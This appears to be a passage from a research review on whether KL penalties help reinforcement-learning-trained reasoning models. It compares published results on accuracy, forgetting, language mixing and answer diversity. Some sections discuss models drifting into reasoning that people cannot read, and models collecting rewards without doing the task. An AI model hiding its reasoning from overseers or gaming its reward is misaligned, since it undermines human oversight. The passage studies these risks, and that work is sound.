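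In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) update the reference model at regular intervals for a different purpose, to shorten a model's reasoning. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens and γ is slightly below 1, so shorter reasoning earns more. A model that changes too fast under this pressure can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The penalty slows each step but allows gradual change. One 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to school mathematics problems shrank from 218 tokens to 170, with accuracy unchanged at 91.1%. The paper does not report results without the penalty.

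### Comparisons that change only the penalty

*Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) compares training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the penalty weight β at 0.001 and at zero. It repeats the comparison with two added rewards, one for short answers and one for answers that would be hard to predict without seeing the question. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares training with and without the penalty for a 3-billion-parameter model that reasons about images.

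| Study and reward | Test | Before training | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, correctness | Five mathematics tests | 41.5% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| The same, plus brevity | Five mathematics tests | 41.5% | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus relevance to the question | Five mathematics tests | 41.5% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| Hong and colleagues, correctness and format | MathVista | 57.8% | 60.5% | 64.1% |
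| The same | MathVerse | 35.0% | 37.5% | 38.9% |

In Han and colleagues' experiments, the penalty hardly mattered. When the reward counted only correctness, removing the penalty raised the average score by 0.6 points, with about two-thirds of that gain coming from one of the five tests. On the hardest test, AIME problems, the model trained with the penalty scored slightly higher. With the reward for relevance, removing the penalty lowered the average by 0.8 points. These differences are small compared with the roughly 12 points that training itself added, and another training run might reverse them.

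Hong and colleagues found a larger difference, 3.6 points on MathVista. Their unpenalized model learned faster at first, but its scores later declined while the penalized model's kept rising. The table probably lists each run's best score, which would not show the decline. The unpenalized model also did worse on general tests of image understanding. Hong and colleagues conclude that it was forgetting what it had learned before this training.

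They then relaxed the penalty only where it seemed to do the most harm. If a share d of the answers to a question are wrong, they multiply the penalty on the correct ones by

1 − e^(e·(d − 1)).

A correct answer receives 29% of the usual penalty when one answer in eight is correct, and 91% when seven in eight are. This weighting raised scores to 66.1% on MathVista and 40.1% on MathVerse, higher than either a uniform penalty or none. A penalty can therefore help a model reason if rare correct answers aren't penalized heavily.

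Results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), which trains models to choose among several ways of reasoning, removing the penalty added an average of 2.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. *KairosVL* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about time series, such as sensor readings. The penalty helped while the model was learning to recognize patterns in the data, but removing it helped later, when the model learned to reason about those patterns.

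*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) covers a case where Liu and colleagues' argument for dropping the penalty does not apply. The models were rewarded for being certain of their answers, with no check on whether the answers were right. Replies tended to shrink drastically during training, and a penalty with β = 0.005 moderately slowed this but did not solve the problem. The result fits the view that a penalty is more useful when a model can get the reward without doing the task.

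The largest model in these comparisons had 7 billion parameters. *DAPO* trained a much larger one but did not compare training with and without the penalty, so these results provide little evidence about how the penalty affects the biggest models.

### Reasoning that people find hard to read

DORA, the Diplomacy agent trained without human games, played well with copies of itself but badly with other players. A reasoning model rewarded only for its final answers could become hard to understand in a similar way, because only the model needs to be able to follow its working. If a private shorthand helps it reach correct answers, the reward will favor that shorthand.

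Ayoub and colleagues saw a small version of this when they applied the pressure for brevity to the whole response. The model sometimes left out formatting that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. It lost points for these mistakes, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. It would lose none for an omission in its working, as long as it could still find the answer.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. In its 2025 report on the R1 models, DeepSeek described the model's reasoning as hard to read and prone to mixing languages. DeepSeek started training the later model, R1, on readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. It found that rewarding readability in this way slightly lowered performance.

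R1-Zero was trained with a penalty, since it used GRPO, which includes one in its original form (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*). But a penalty with a low weight would do little to stop a model from switching languages. At a weight of β = 0.001, a model that always made a switch the reference model makes once in a thousand times would lose only 0.007 points, compared with the 1 point it gets for a correct answer. Language mixing can therefore appear with or without a penalty.

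Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Most of them, with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception, produced some reasoning that people and other AI models could not follow before giving a readable answer. The reasoning became less legible on harder questions. When Jose made models use only the legible parts, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped produce the answers. But when a model tried the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more likely to succeed. The models differ in their data, rewards and training methods, so the study cannot show whether a stronger KL penalty would have kept their reasoning legible.

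Some unreadable text has a simpler cause in how the training signal is averaged. *DAPO* reports gibberish and repeated words in very long answers, and attributes them partly to GRPO giving each answer equal weight regardless of length. Each token in a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the correction it would receive in a wrong answer of 500, so long stretches of nonsense are barely discouraged. Weighting every token equally made training more stable and controlled answer length better.

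A KL penalty does not always prevent such faults. During NVIDIA's training, the model began to repeat its answers and fail to stop, even though the penalty was active. NVIDIA dealt with this by penalizing responses that did not end properly. As with DeepSeek's reward for using one language, targeting the specific fault was more effective than relying on a general penalty for change.

Odd remarks in a model's reasoning may also predate reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave math problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. Its answers already contained "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking," and one had "awkward silence" between two steps. People write such things online, so a model that produces them has not necessarily drifted from human text.

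### How far an unpenalized model moves

A model can become more accurate without changing its writing much. If it solved a problem with probability p and then kept only its correct answers, in their original proportions, its divergence from the original model would be ln(1/p). That is 1.4 when p is 25% and 4.6 when p is 1%. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, even the larger figure averages less than 0.005 per token. Writing in a private code would usually require a far greater divergence.

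Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model because the model learns from answers it wrote itself. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found this tendency even without a KL penalty. Their models also forgot less than models trained to imitate examples from elsewhere. This may explain why unpenalized language models usually still write recognizable English. DORA started from random play, so it had no human behavior to stay close to. HumanDNVI, which started from human play and then drifted away from it, is a closer comparison.

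Models trained with a weaker penalty or none may not stay near the original, however. Hong and colleagues' unpenalized model lost some of its general ability, and *DAPO* expects large changes. Han and colleagues take the small differences between their models' scores as a sign that the models stayed near the original. But similar scores are weak evidence, because models can reach the same answers through very different reasoning.

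None of this evidence settles whether removing the penalty makes reasoning harder to read. Han and colleagues and Hong and colleagues compared scores and answer lengths but didn't measure how easily people could follow the reasoning. Jose measured legibility but compared finished models. A direct test would train one model at several values of β and ask people to read the reasoning each version produces.

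### Does the penalty hold back new solutions?

A new solution to a mathematics problem, like a new strategy in chess, works without anyone else having to adopt it. A penalty for departing from a model trained on existing text may therefore only hinder the search for one. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* explains its results this way, arguing that the penalty kept its models from exploring enough. Hong and colleagues add that the problem is worst on hard questions. If the reference model nearly always fails, any reliable way of succeeding departs far from it, so the penalty discourages the answers that would most improve the model.

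The penalty weights in these studies are too low to rule out such answers. At β = 0.001, even a one-in-a-million solution loses only 0.014 points, against a reward of 1. When removing a very small penalty raises scores, it is more likely because the model learns faster than because it gains access to solutions the penalty had ruled out.

Training can reinforce only what the model writes, which is a stricter limit than the penalty and resembles Diplodocus's list of candidates. If the model finds a solution once in a thousand attempts and writes 16 answers per question, the solution appears among those 16 only about 1.6% of the time, and removing the penalty does not raise that chance.

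The opposing view is that the penalty protects the variety that new solutions come from. Dymetman describes growing evidence that training makes reasoning models more likely to answer correctly on the first try but can make them less likely to find a correct answer in many tries. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. With 100 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training teaches it to solve one problem every time and the other never, its average success rate on the first try rises from 10% to 50%, but after 100 attempts at each it still solves only one.

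Dymetman attributes part of this loss to how a right-or-wrong reward works. For example, a question might have five possible answers, three of them correct, and a base model might give those three with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A model that always gives the first correct answer earns the maximum reward, and so does one that gives all three in their original proportions (20%, 44% and 36%). The two models therefore score the same unless there is a penalty for moving away from the base model. A penalty with weight β subtracts 2.3β from the first model's score but only 0.7β from the second's, so any positive weight favors the more varied model.

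This advantage can disappear in practice, because a real network may be unable to represent the ideal mix exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect models for the same question. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the three correct answers in their original proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer in 88% of cases. Their divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22. The more varied model scores higher if

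0.78β > 0.05,

which requires β to be above about 0.064. Below that, the extra accuracy outweighs the penalty, and training favors the model that has nearly stopped giving the other answers. The threshold depends on the example, but the weights that developers use for reasoning models are often far lower. A very small penalty may therefore protect little of the variety that its defenders value.

NVIDIA nevertheless found that a penalty weight of 0.0001 helped. Without a penalty, its model's choices quickly became much less random. A small penalty reduced this effect, as did a higher clipping limit, and NVIDIA used both. The higher limit came from *DAPO*, which treated the same loss of variety without a penalty. However, more randomness does not necessarily mean more new solutions, and in NVIDIA's tests one setting that kept choices more random did not improve learning.

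*Scaling Up RL* suggests that papers disagree about the penalty partly because they start from different models. A base model has to change a great deal to learn to reason at length, but changes that large could do more damage to a model that already reasons well. *DAPO* and Liu and colleagues' work fit this explanation, since both dropped the penalty and started from base models. But the 7-billion-parameter model in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and it still did better without the penalty.

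Another option is to reverse the divergence, which penalizes a model most for abandoning answers that the reference model often gives. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes this reversed penalty, and another that combines both directions, to keep reasoning models varied. Dymetman would measure the divergence from only the reference model's correct answers, so that a model would have to keep many ways of being right but not the reference model's mistakes.
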